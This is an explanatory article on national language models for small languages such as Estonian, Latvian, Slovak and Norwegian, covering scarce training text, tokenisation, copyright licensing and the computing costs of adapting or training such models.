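# National AI language models for small languages, and the money and computing power that limit them

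## What is a sovereign model for a small language?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots, translation tools and writing assistants all run on such models. The most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, come mostly from American companies and learn mostly from English. As a result, they serve small languages less well, meaning languages with few speakers and little digital text. *Small Languages, Big Models* (Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik, 2026) reports about 5.1 million speakers of Lithuanian worldwide, 2.2 million of Latvian and 1.3 million of Estonian.

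A national model is a language model that people in a country build or commission to serve their own language. Calling it sovereign adds a claim about control, which means little without specifying what the country controls.

### The basic terms

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words split by a program called a tokeniser. A common English word is usually one token, but words in small languages tend to break into more pieces. The Estonian National Corpus, the country's main collection of digital text, held 3.8 billion words in 2023, according to Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) cleaned that edition and ran it through the tokeniser of Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta. They got 8.6 billion tokens, more than two per word.

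Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts to improve its predictions. The version of Llama that the Estonian team used has 8 billion of them. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. The Chinese model Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments by Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026). In the same format, just storing them would fill 25 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

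Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in its text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde pretrained a model of 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. A team can also take a model that someone else has pretrained and train it further on text in its own language, which is called continued pretraining. The Estonian team did this with Llama, mixing the 8.6 billion Estonian tokens with about 27 billion tokens of English, computer code, mathematics and instructions with worked answers.

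After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers show it requests paired with good responses, and often follow up with pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The Estonian team assembled 766,000 request-and-response pairs for the first step, some in Estonian and many in English. No Estonian data existed for the second step, so they used an English set unchanged.

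An open-weight model is one whose parameters ("weights") other people can download, run and modify. Llama and Tilde's model are both open-weight. Companies often call such models "open source", but Lu and colleagues point out that most come without full details of their training data and process. For example, the Estonian team wanted to include some of Llama's original training text so that the model would not lose what it had already learned while being trained on Estonian. Meta had not released that text, so the team had to approximate the mixture from Meta's published description.

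The usual unit for computing time is the GPU-hour, one hour of work by one AI processor. Eight processors running for a week use 1,344 GPU-hours. Tilde's pretraining took about 1.5 million. Processors differ a lot in speed, so GPU-hours on different machines are only roughly comparable.

### Two meanings of "small language model"

In the AI industry, a "small language model" is a model with few parameters, typically under about 40 billion, whatever language it handles. "Compact model" is a clearer name. A model *for* a small language can be any size, and a compact model may work mainly in a large language, as Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, does in English. Some of the best Slovak comes from very large general models. In *Training of large language model Mistral on Slovak language data*, Bednár, Dobeš and Garabík (2025) credit GPT-4 and Claude with strong Slovak, and say they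 made another model because those two are closed and proprietary.

Still, national models are very often small, mainly because of money. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so doubling the parameters about doubles the cost of training on the same text. A team with only a few processors therefore picks a small model. *Open Llama2 Model for the Lithuanian Language* (2024) describes two Lithuanian models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, adapted on eight processors. The Slovak researchers started from Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, and used 10,000 GPU-hours.

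Scarce text also favors a smaller model, at least when training from scratch, because a larger model needs more text to make good use of its parameters. Once the model is trained, a university or ministry can run a compact one every day on its own modest hardware, which it could not do with a trillion-parameter model. Compactness is not an advantage for the language itself, and most of these teams would presumably train something bigger if they could afford it.

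### What can be sovereign

A country can control the text, the model, the computers, and the people able to build with them. Lu and colleagues treat expertise, data and computing as separate demands on any government that wants to build a model, and a country can have plenty of one and almost none of another. The mix varies across four recent projects. Two of them used LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. It belongs to EuroHPC, the joint body of the EU and participating states that funds shared supercomputers and awards time on them. Another of the four is a newer Slovak model, which the Ľ. Štúr Institute of Linguistics presents in *Qwen3-14B-sk, v0.1*.

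| Project | Text in the language | Starting model | Computers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EstLLM, by Dorkin and colleagues | Estonian National Corpus | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, United States) | LUMI, Finland | Estonian universities and the Institute of the Estonian Language |
| TildeOpen, by Bergmanis and colleagues | Mostly public web collections | None: trained from nothing | LUMI, Finland | Tilde, a Latvian company |
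| Mistral-SK-7b, by Bednár and colleagues | Araneum Slovacum, a Slovak web corpus | Mistral 7B (Mistral AI, France) | Leonardo, Italy | Slovak researchers |
| Qwen3-14B-sk, by the Ľ. Štúr Institute of Linguistics and partners | Slovak text | Qwen3 14B (Alibaba, China) | Leonardo, and PERUN at the Technical University of Košice | Slovak Academy of Sciences, the Košice university and partners |

No project in the table is domestic in every column. EstLLM comes closest to what most people would picture as a national project, with an Estonian team, an Estonian corpus and grants from the Estonian education ministry. But it started from an American model and used computing time on a machine in another country.

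Those two dependencies are different in kind. Meta can stop publishing new models or change the licence on the next one, but it cannot take back a model Estonia has already downloaded. Llama also had a substitute: the same team adapted Apertus 8B, a Swiss public-interest model, although the Llama version performed better. Computing time gets used up, and each new model needs more of it. The team drew on Estonia's national share of LUMI's hours, which leaves the country less dependent than if it rented from a foreign company, but more dependent than if it owned the machine.

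Tilde controls more of its model than the Estonian team does of its own. Its engineers built their own tokeniser and trained every parameter themselves, but they followed the published design of Llama 3 and trained on 768 processors from the American company AMD. By contrast, part of the computing for the newer Slovak model was done in Slovakia, but its starting parameters came from China.

The Lithuanian and Estonian national models learned part of how to answer in their own languages from American models. The Lithuanian developers needed Lithuanian instructions for post-training, and got many of them by having ChatGPT translate an English set. The Estonian team used Google's Gemma 3 to produce additional Estonian examples.

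"Sovereign" is therefore best read as a matter of degree, with the degree stated for each of the four things. Lu and colleagues similarly arrange a government's options on a scale along which both control and cost rise. The government can pay a foreign company for each request, license a private copy of a company's model, adapt an open-weight model, or train its own from scratch. Lu and colleagues also count a university's or a private firm's work as "building", provided the state keeps effective influence over how the model develops. Whether that control is worth having when a foreign model gives better answers is a separate question.

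### From dictionaries to models

States were paying for language infrastructure, such as dictionaries, long before chatbots existed. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an essay for the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch, places national models in that tradition. Speakers of French or German take their dictionaries for granted, but much of Central Europe had to build such works from scratch. Kayser-Bril dates the completion of the Estonian etymological dictionary to 2013 and of the Slovak one to 2016. Governments now talk about models in the same terms. In January 2026, the head of Serbia's e-government services announced a national model as an instrument of "state sovereignty".

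The Slovak National Corpus shows what this work involves. A corpus is a searchable collection of text, usually with grammatical labels on each word. Šimková (2012), a member of the corpus team, describes in *Príklad reagovania slovenskej vedy na medzinárodné trendy a na potreby verejnosti* how Slovak dictionary-makers previously relied on more than 5 million paper slips with short quotations, filed alphabetically in boxes. Their institute stopped adding slips in the early 1990s because the money ran out. Computers began to arrive, at first mainly as gifts from sponsors or private purchases by enthusiastic staff. A few people built a digital collection alongside their other duties, and after about six years it held some 25 million words with no grammatical labels.

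Politics then helped, because Slovakia was preparing to join the European Union and wanted to do so as an equal, and its law on the state language stressed the state's duty to study and develop Slovak. Approval still took almost two years. The government founded the corpus department by a resolution of 13 February 2002, on the culture ministry's initiative, as the Slovak National Corpus recounts in *About the Department*.

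The first team had seven members, most of whom had little experience of computational linguistics, and they learned much of it from Czech colleagues in Brno and Prague. Staffing remained the main constraint. In its final report on 2003 to 2006, *Komplexné spracovanie slovenského jazyka a jeho elektronizácia na účely jazykovedného výskumu*, the Ľ. Štúr Institute complained that no Slovak university offered a degree in the subject, and that staff kept leaving because the pay, especially for programmers, was too low for the skills required.

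Getting the text was slow as well. By the end of 2006 the department had agreements with 435 providers, and in that year alone it added nearly 60,000 scanned pages, with about 30 students and other helpers a month correcting them. Journalism made up 95% of the 2004 edition, simply because newspapers were what existed in electronic form. The corpus grew from 30 million tokens in August 2003 to 350 million in early 2007 and 719 million in 2011. (Corpus linguists count a word or a punctuation mark as one token, so a model's tokeniser would give higher figures.)

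Kayser-Bril puts the state's spending on all this at about €30,000 a year since 2002. The contracts show roughly ten times as much, at least for the past decade. The Slovak education ministry's *Zmluva o združení prostriedkov na tvorbu a rozvoj Slovenského národného korpusu* (2017) set the total at between €307,000 and €316,000 a year. The education and culture ministries each paid €75,000 of that, up from €60,000 before 2017, and the Slovak Academy of Sciences covered the wages. A second contract under the same title, which runs from 2022 to 31 December 2026, raises the total to between €313,000 and €320,000 a year.

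The correction changes the comparison with other countries. Kayser-Bril says Estonia invests close to €1 million a year in language resources. That would be more than thirty times Slovak spending using the lower figure, but it is about three times using the contracts. The Slovak operation was still frugal, as the Academy's planned minimum for wages and social contributions works out at under €17,000 a year for each of the ten staff.

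Two decades of this produced less text for a Slovak language model than one might expect. *Importance and advances in Language Data Processing in Slovakia* (Garabík, 2024) gives the size of the national corpus as 1.6 billion. That is less than a third of the roughly 5 billion needed to teach an existing model a new language, which is the cheaper way to build one. The paper gives 7 billion for text collected from the Slovak web and 13 trillion for GPT-4. The national corpus's texts also came free of charge under licences for non-commercial use, which suited lexicographers but are a poor fit for a general-purpose model. Bednár and colleagues trained on the web corpus instead.

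The expertise carried over better. Garabík worked on the corpus department's grammatical tools in its first years and co-wrote the 2025 paper on the Slovak Mistral model with two others. Slovakia's modest annual budget may have secured the people more reliably than the other three things that can be sovereign.

### Build, help or share

A country in this position has three options. It can build its own model, either from scratch or by adapting an open-weight one. It can help foreign companies train their models on its language, mainly by giving them text. Or it can share a model with other countries, as the design of Tilde's model, which covers 34 European languages, allows. A government can combine these options. Estonia, for example, now offers Meta the Estonian National Corpus, which was also used to train EstLLM.

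## Why is there too little text to train on?

All three options require text in the language. Bergmanis and colleagues counted the text they could gather for the 34 languages of Tilde's model. They pooled several large public collections of web pages, removed spam, duplicates and badly formed documents, and split the rest into tokens with their own tokeniser.

| Language | Unique tokens (billions) | Average passes over the text in training |
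|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Icelandic | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Latvian | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| Norwegian | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| Estonian | 15.4 | 1.7 |
| Lithuanian | 18.0 | 1.5 |
| Czech | 44.6 | 1 |
| English | 397.4 | 1 |

English has about 230 times as much text as Icelandic on the team's list. Latgalian, a regional language of eastern Latvia, has the least, with about 10 million tokens, or roughly a hundred novels. The amount of text is only loosely related to the number of speakers. Estonian has fewer speakers than Latvian but over 50% more text.

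These are one team's counts after its own filtering, and the English figure greatly understates how much English text exists. French and German both come to exactly 176.6 billion, which looks like a cap the team set. EuroLLM, another European model, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and about half of its data was English, according to Bergmanis and colleagues. That is about 2 trillion tokens of English, more than a thousand times the Icelandic count.

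For small languages, estimates of the available text differ by roughly a factor of two. Dorkin and colleagues compared three Estonian collections, all counted with Llama's tokeniser. The Estonian National Corpus had 8.6 billion tokens after cleaning, and FineWeb-2, a public web collection, had 15.9 billion. The third collection was the team's own attempt to gather everything. It merged the national corpus with Estonian pages from five web collections, but had only 19.1 billion tokens. The collections overlap heavily because they all copy the same web, so there is probably not much more Estonian to find online.

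### How large a model the text can support

The usual yardstick for how much text a model needs comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), a paper from Google's DeepMind. The researchers trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best use of a fixed computing budget. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then used this ratio to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed a model four times its size that was trained on much less text.

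The Chinchilla rule gives 85 million parameters for Icelandic (1.7 billion ÷ 20). That is smaller than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The same calculation gives 770 million parameters for Estonian and 25 million for Maltese.

The rule is about using a computing budget efficiently, so 85 million parameters is not a hard limit. A larger model would still learn a little more from the same Icelandic text, up to the size at which it would mostly memorise the text.

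Since 2022, developers have moved towards even more text per parameter. Tilde trained its 30-billion-parameter model on about 67 tokens per parameter. EuroLLM's 22-billion-parameter version had about 180, and the Spanish model ALIA about 170. Hoffmann and colleagues counted only the cost of training, but developers who expect many users also consider the cost of running the model. They train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. At 170 tokens per parameter, the Icelandic text would be enough for a model of only 10 million parameters.

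An obvious remedy is to show the model the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly that stops working. Up to about four passes, they found, repeated text is nearly as good as new text, and after that each pass adds less. They fitted a formula in which U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass:

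effective tokens = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

Training on the Icelandic text four times (R = 3) would be equivalent to training on about 6.3 billion new tokens, enough for a model of about 320 million parameters under the Chinchilla rule. More repetition could raise this to at most about 28 billion tokens, enough for about 1.4 billion parameters. These figures are rough because the constant comes from experiments on English.

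Bergmanis and colleagues capped repetition at 2.5 passes, well short of that. They were saving some text for later work and worried about copyright, since a model that has seen a document many times is more likely to reproduce it word for word. After training, they gave the model the first halves of 965 documents and compared its continuations with the real second halves. Most of the close matches were computer code or translations. One was a long Estonian medical text that had been accidentally included in the training data at least five times.

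Repetition helped the Estonian team even less, as they were adapting an already trained model. One pass over the national corpus raised Llama's average score on Estonian tests from 54.0% to 69.5%. A second pass raised it to 70.2% and a third to 70.4%, and human judges saw no improvement from the second pass. Dorkin and colleagues suggest that Llama had already learned much of how language works, so it had less to gain from repeated text than a model trained from scratch. They expect better or more varied text to help more.

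The 1.7 billion tokens of Icelandic are too few to train a general assistant on their own, so developers rely on text in other languages for most of the model's knowledge of the world. Even counting repeated text, Icelandic made up only about 0.2% of the training data for Tilde's model.

### More tokens for the same sentence

Each token also holds less text in a small language. Byte pair encoding, the usual way to build a tokeniser, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text. It stops when the vocabulary is full, often at around 130,000 pieces. If the sample is mostly English, most of the joins produce English words, and Estonian words stay split into short pieces.

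The instructions that Dorkin and colleagues gave their Estonian judges include the sentence "Kui mudelite vastused on samaväärselt head või halvad, vali viik," which means "If the models' answers are equally good or bad, choose a tie." The English version has 12 common words and three punctuation marks, so it should take about 15 tokens. The Estonian version has only ten words, but it would take about 23 tokens at the Estonian National Corpus's average of at least 2.26 Llama tokens per word.

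That is about 50% more tokens for the same meaning, and the computation needed to train on the sentence rises roughly in proportion. So does the cost of using the model, because commercial services charge by the token. Less text also fits into the limited number of tokens a model can take in at once. The Estonian team trained on stretches of 4,096 tokens, enough for about 270 sentences like the example in English but only about 180 in Estonian.

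A developer who trains a model from scratch can fix much of this by adjusting the tokeniser. Bergmanis and colleagues kept adjusting the sample of text used to train their tokeniser until each of 17 chosen languages needed a similar number of tokens for the same sentences. Icelandic, Maltese and Norwegian were not among the 17, and each got 20 million bytes in a sample of more than 4 billion bytes.

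This makes token counts hard to compare. A tokeniser that cuts a language into smaller fragments produces more tokens from the same text, so Icelandic's 1.7 billion tokens probably hold less text than 1.7 billion Estonian tokens would. Tilde's Estonian collection is probably larger than FineWeb-2's, even though it has 15.4 billion tokens to FineWeb-2's 15.9 billion, because Tilde's tokens are longer on average.

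### Many forms of each word

Grammar adds to the difficulty. In the sample sentence, the single word "Mudelite" means "of the models". Estonian nouns have 14 cases in both singular and plural, while an English noun has little more than "model" and "models". The stem can also change, as when "halb" (bad) becomes "halvad" in the plural, so a piece that fits one form may not fit the other. The same amount of text is spread over many more forms, so each one appears less often in training.

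A model trained on too little text uses wrong word endings or makes up words. In *Localizing AI*, Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2025) asked several models ten open questions in Lithuanian and Latvian, and native-speaking linguists marked the mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got 13.0% of its Lithuanian words and 18.5% of its Latvian words wrong. About 4% of its words did not exist in the language.

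Others have since repeated the one-in-six figure without its conditions. It comes from a pilot in which Llama's Latvian answers totalled just 362 words. The researchers also used a compressed copy of the model, and compression alone lowered its score on a reading test by ten percentage points. The 70-billion-parameter Llama made errors in 7.7% of Lithuanian words and 11.3% of Latvian words, while OpenAI's GPT-4o made errors in 3.4% and 2.5%, respectively. All these models date from 2024.

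Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues blame the shortage of text more than the grammar, and their evidence is fairly good. Czech is also heavily inflected, but it has more than twice as much text as Lithuanian, Latvian or Estonian in Tilde's count. The smaller Llama answered 74% of reading questions correctly in Czech, against 62% in Lithuanian, 58% in Latvian and 56% in Estonian. The two Lithuanian national models, adapted from Llama 2 with extra Lithuanian text, got only about one word in a hundred wrong, although they answered just four or five of the ten questions correctly. Rich inflection seems to increase the amount of text a model needs, but a model trained on enough text can handle it.

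### Junk in the web text

Some of the text that does exist is bad enough to harm models trained on it. Kayser-Bril writes that enthusiasts for Greenland spent years filling the Greenlandic Wikipedia with gibberish from poor translation tools. Greenlandic has under 60,000 speakers and very little other text online, so a few thousand bad articles, which would be a tiny share of the English web, can be a large share of what a model learns from. A system trained on these pages could also produce more bad translations, which people would then post online, adding to the bad text available for training.

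Low-quality web text is also a problem for larger languages such as Estonian. When Dorkin and colleagues looked through the Estonian part of FineWeb-2 by hand, they found many websites with poor machine translations. They trained Llama separately on each of their three Estonian collections. The smallest, the national corpus, gave the best average score at 62.2%, followed by FineWeb-2 at 61.3% and the large merged collection at 59.6%. The gap was widest in grammar, where the model trained on the national corpus scored 72.1% and the one trained on the merged collection 59.0%. The merged collection gave slightly better results on several other tests, including school exams. Adding more web text may therefore teach a model a few more facts but make its Estonian worse.

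Automatic filters catch little machine-translated text. They typically check that a page is in the right language, has words of normal length and is not mostly symbols or lists. Machine translation passes all these tests. Bergmanis and colleagues therefore went through the 300 most common web domains in each language and removed the bad ones, a task that requires people who know the language.

Some pollution is deliberate. Bergmanis and colleagues describe Pravda, a pro-Russian network of more than 190 websites that published over 3.6 million articles in several languages in 2024. The articles were apparently meant mainly for the training data of language models rather than for human readers. The team blocked those sites and removed about 5% of its Russian documents, on topics such as war and geopolitics.

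### Who owns the good text

Careful, edited writing is mostly in books, newspapers and the files of institutions, and much of it never reaches the open web. The Estonian team's best set of instructions, for example, consisted of 46,000 questions from the public about Estonian usage, each with a professional linguist's answer. The Institute of the Estonian Language let the team train on them but has not made them public. In Iceland, the language technology centre Almannarómur is asking companies for text that contains their specialist vocabulary. One contributor, the bank Landsbankinn, describes its part in *Contribute to the digital future of Icelandic* (2025).

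Most of the remaining text is under copyright. EU law allows research organisations to copy text for automated analysis, and allows anyone else to do so unless the owner has objected in a machine-readable form. Bergmanis and colleagues did not copy text from the web themselves. They used public collections and relied on the makers of those collections to have respected such objections. The collections do not include newspaper archives behind paywalls or novels that exist only on paper.

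Norway has gone further than most countries in finding out how useful this text is for training. Its publishers must by law deposit their publications with the National Library, which has been digitising its collection since 2006. After the library raised the question of copyright in training Norwegian models, the culture ministry asked it on 8 December 2023 to investigate, according to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology's *The project "MIMIR" on copyrighted content*. The university joined the resulting project, Mímir, along with the University of Oslo. The National Library of Norway's *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024) says the project's purpose is to measure how copyrighted material affects the performance of Norwegian models.

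The collection was very large for a small language. The National Library of Norway's *The Mimir Project Technical Report* (2025) gives a total of about 26 billion words for the books and newspapers still in copyright. About two-thirds of that was in books, with 12.4 billion words of non-fiction and 5.3 billion of fiction. Tilde collected 10.8 billion tokens of Norwegian, mostly from the web, and a token is usually shorter than a word. The library therefore held more than twice as much Norwegian as a careful team could collect from public sources.

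The Mímir researchers trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters each, which took 270,000 GPU-hours. They kept the design the same and varied the text to compare training with and without the copyrighted material. They also tried fiction, non-fiction, newspapers, translated books and books originally written in Norwegian separately, and tested the models on a new set of Norwegian tasks. Adding books and newspapers together tended to improve the results, but adding only fiction seemed to make them worse.

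The government then commissioned the National Library of Norway to build models for Sámi and for Norwegian's two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. According to its *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), the library also had to seek agreements with rights-holders so that it could publish the models lawfully. It spent 2025 hiring people and negotiating.

The outcome was a contract dated 19 December 2025 with Kopinor, which licenses copyrighted works on behalf of more than twenty Norwegian associations of writers, publishers and artists. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) sets the payment at 45 million kroner (about €4 million) for 2026, rising each year with consumer prices. That is more than ten times the roughly €320,000 a year set by the Slovak National Corpus's current contract. If the newspapers the Norwegian contract covers contain about as many words as those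 in Mímir (some 8 or 9 billion), Norway is paying roughly 5 kroner a year per thousand words. By autumn 2026 the money was ready to be paid out to the newspapers, as their association, Mediebedriftene, announced in *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026).

Norway's contract covers less text than Mímir tested. It includes only newspaper articles at least a year old. It excludes books, magazines and the trade press, so about two-thirds of the copyrighted words in Mímir remain off limits. Publishers can withdraw their papers from future training. The library may not pass the text on, and a Norwegian company that wants it must make its own deal with the owners. Sweden has also reached an agreement with its publishers, while Estonia has chosen to offer its national corpus openly.

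The National Library of Norway released its first models, called Borealis, in May 2026 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In August it launched the first Bokmål and Nynorsk models to use newspaper text in both pretraining and later training, as Digi.no reported in *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. Anyone may download them, but the contract also determines the licence terms. The library's published terms forbid users to try to extract the training text or to run a service whose main purpose is to replace the newspapers. These terms already hinder research. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026), which compares Borealis 2 with the model it was built on, leaves out the raw answers partly because the licence restricts every use of the model's output.

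That underlying model is Google's Gemma 4. The contract's preamble criticises the technology giants for building AI "largely based on unlawful use of copyrighted works", but a later clause excludes what a base model learned before the library received it. In *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, Nygård-Hansen (2026) calls Borealis an important step towards Norwegian control that also shows how far the country still is from real digital sovereignty. Norway started from an American model even though it had more text than exists in almost any other small language and the money to license some of it.

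## How much computing does a national model need, and what does it cost?

Developers estimate the computation needed to train a model with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

An operation is one addition or one multiplication. To predict the next token, a model does about one of each per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an American open model, credits this formula to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues.

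For Tilde's model, the formula gives 6 × 30 billion × 2 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²³ operations. The Llama version of EstLLM has 8 billion parameters, and its continued pretraining used 47.9 billion tokens, including about 12 billion in a warm-up stage. The same formula gives 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, so training Tilde's model from scratch took about 157 times as much computation as adapting Llama to Estonian.

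Adaptation takes this little computing because Meta had already done most of the training. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, according to Lu and colleagues. For the 8-billion-parameter version, that took about 7 × 10²³ operations, twice as many as Tilde's entire run and roughly 300 times as many as the Estonian team added.

### Counting processors

The two teams may have counted GPU-hours differently, although the ratio between their reported figures seems to agree with the formula. Tilde's run took about 1.5 million GPU-hours and the Estonian one 10,592, a ratio of about 142. Both used LUMI's AMD MI250X chips, each of which contains two processors that software treats as separate GPUs. Dorkin and colleagues counted each processor as a GPU, since they list eight GPUs for each machine with four chips. Bergmanis and colleagues almost certainly counted whole chips, since they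 report 768 GPUs but divided the work into 8 × 192 = 1,536 parallel parts.

If Tilde's 1.5 million hours also refer to whole chips, they must be doubled to compare with the Estonian hours, and the ratio rises to about 280. The run would then have lasted 81 days, compared with three and a half days for EstLLM on 128 half-chips. There is some reason to doubt this reading, because it implies that each half-chip did about 33 trillion operations per second for Tilde, while the Estonian team got 60 trillion from the same hardware. If Tilde's hours refer to half-chips, the speed is 67 trillion, much closer to the Estonian figure. The slower speed is still possible, because a large model spread over many chips loses time passing data between them. The formula's ratio of 157 doesn't depend on how anyone counts chips.

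GPU-hours can differ even between models of the same size. The Estonian team's adaptation of Apertus, also an 8-billion-parameter model, took 15,744 GPU-hours, almost 50% more than the Llama version, for only 2% more tokens.

The formula can also catch errors. Lu and colleagues list 1,350 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip for a 9-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION, Singapore's model for Southeast Asian languages. Its developers adapted this version with about 200 billion tokens. If 1,350 hours is the total across all chips, each chip would have had to do 2,200 trillion operations per second, which is above the H100's peak of 2,000 trillion. If it is instead how long the run lasted on its eight chips, the total is 10,800 GPU-hours and the speed per chip falls to a believable 280 trillion.

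### What the hours would cost to rent

Both teams used publicly funded time on LUMI, so neither paid a market price. Rental prices give an idea of what the same work would cost elsewhere, but multiplying Tilde's hours by the hourly price of an H100 would overstate the cost, because an H100 does several times as much work per hour as the MI250X chips in LUMI. It is safer to estimate the cost from the number of operations the training required.

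*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. The main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that this run took about 1.05 million H100-hours, so each chip did about 280 trillion operations per second. At the price used in *Olmo 3*, $2 per H100-hour, 10¹⁸ operations cost about $2.

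A more recent estimate is higher. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes $1.50 an hour for a slower chip running at 40% of its peak speed, which works out at $3.40 per 10¹⁸ operations. Together the two prices give a range:

- **EstLLM:** about $4,600 to $7,800
- **Tilde's model:** about $720,000 to $1.2 million

A single university department could afford EstLLM's final run. The price of Tilde's is closer to the size of a national research grant, but still small for public infrastructure.

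Olmo 3 is a useful comparison for Tilde because the two models are nearly the same size. Ettinger and colleagues put its cost at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s. Pretraining and related stages took about 47 of those days, and post-training took nine. Olmo 3 cost more than Tilde mainly because it trained on almost three times as many tokens.

Post-training can be much cheaper than that. In *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) turned an 8-billion-parameter Thai model into a general assistant in about two days on eight H100s, which costs under $800 at $2 per GPU-hour. The Estonian team's post-training took only 266 GPU-hours. However, both teams used larger models to help. The Thai researchers, for example, had a Chinese model with 235 billion parameters write the answers to their Thai training prompts.

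### Buying the chips instead

A country may prefer to own its computers. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates what that would cost Brazil and Mexico. The planned model is far larger than Tilde's, with a computing budget of 3 × 10²⁴ operations based on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and the formula uses the smaller number.

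Malagon and colleagues priced an H100 at $33,000 and an A100, its slower predecessor, at $12,000, and added 30% for the rest of the machine. They compared training over 90 days with training over 150, which needs about 40% fewer chips. The total came to $8–14 million for H100s and $19–32 million for A100s, with electricity under $0.4 million in every case. They concluded that both countries could afford such a model and that the newer chips were better value.

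The H100 estimate is probably much too low. It assumes that each chip runs at 55% of its peak speed in an 8-bit number format, or about 1,100 trillion operations per second. At that speed the job would take about 750,000 H100-hours. DeepSeek-V3 itself, which also used 8-bit arithmetic, took 3.7 times as long: 2.79 million hours on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That many hours would raise the H100 cost to about $31–51 million. The A100 estimate also looks too low, but by less. If the A100s ran at 40% of peak speed rather than 55%, their cost would rise to about $27–45 million, and the newer chips would lose their cost advantage.

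A smaller problem with Brazil's figures is that Malagon and colleagues list a 16% import duty on chips for Brazil and none for Mexico, yet their hardware totals for the two countries are almost identical. Adding the duty to the most expensive H100 option would raise the original estimate for Brazil to about $16 million.

Even the corrected H100 range stays just under the $52 million ceiling that Malagon and colleagues took from the first-year investment in a Mexican public internet programme, so their main conclusion may still hold.

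A country that buys its chips also keeps them after training its first model. At the study's prices, an H100 with its share of the machine costs about $43,000, as much as renting one continuously for nearly two and a half years at $2 an hour. A country that trains one model and then leaves the machine idle would do better to rent. Extending the schedule to 150 days saves money only for a buyer, who needs fewer chips, because a renter still pays for the same number of chip-hours.

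### The frontier on the same scale

AI companies usually keep their training computation secret. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic that this includes post-training. Because the figure covers only most of the models, the largest may have used more.

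The table compares the final training runs. It includes the largest version of the Swiss model Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Lu and colleagues. The costs in every row are based on the same two prices per operation.

| Model | Operations | Computing at rental prices |
|---|---|---|
| EstLLM, adapted from Llama | 2.3 × 10²¹ | $4,600–7,800 |
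| Tilde's model | 3.6 × 10²³ | $0.7–1.2 million |
| Olmo 3, main pretraining run | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $2.1–3.6 million |
| Brazil and Mexico study | 3 × 10²⁴ | $6–10 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $13–21 million |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under $200–340 million |

A model at Anthropic's 10²⁶ mark would have taken about 280 times as much computation as Tilde's and over 40,000 times as much as the Estonian adaptation, but no more than 16 times as much as Apertus.

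That factor makes Apertus look closer to the frontier than it is, because companies differ in how much ability they get from each operation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed many recent gains to better algorithms rather than more computing, and said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A national team with the same 10²⁶ operations would not get the same model without the unpublished methods and the people who know how to use them. Lu and colleagues describe engineers at this level earning as much as professional athletes. Methods do spread, however, and a small country stands to gain more from a better published algorithm than from the chips it could afford.

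The usual totals may also leave out some computing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that developers now rely heavily on training data written by other models and on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Both can take a lot of uncounted computing.

### Experiments and failed runs

A team rarely gets a model right the first time. Dorkin and colleagues report that all their experiments took roughly 100,000 GPU-hours, more than nine times the final Llama run. They used some of that time on the Apertus version and some to test which Estonian text worked best and whether repeating it helped. At the rental prices above, all the experiments would cost about $43,000 to $74,000.

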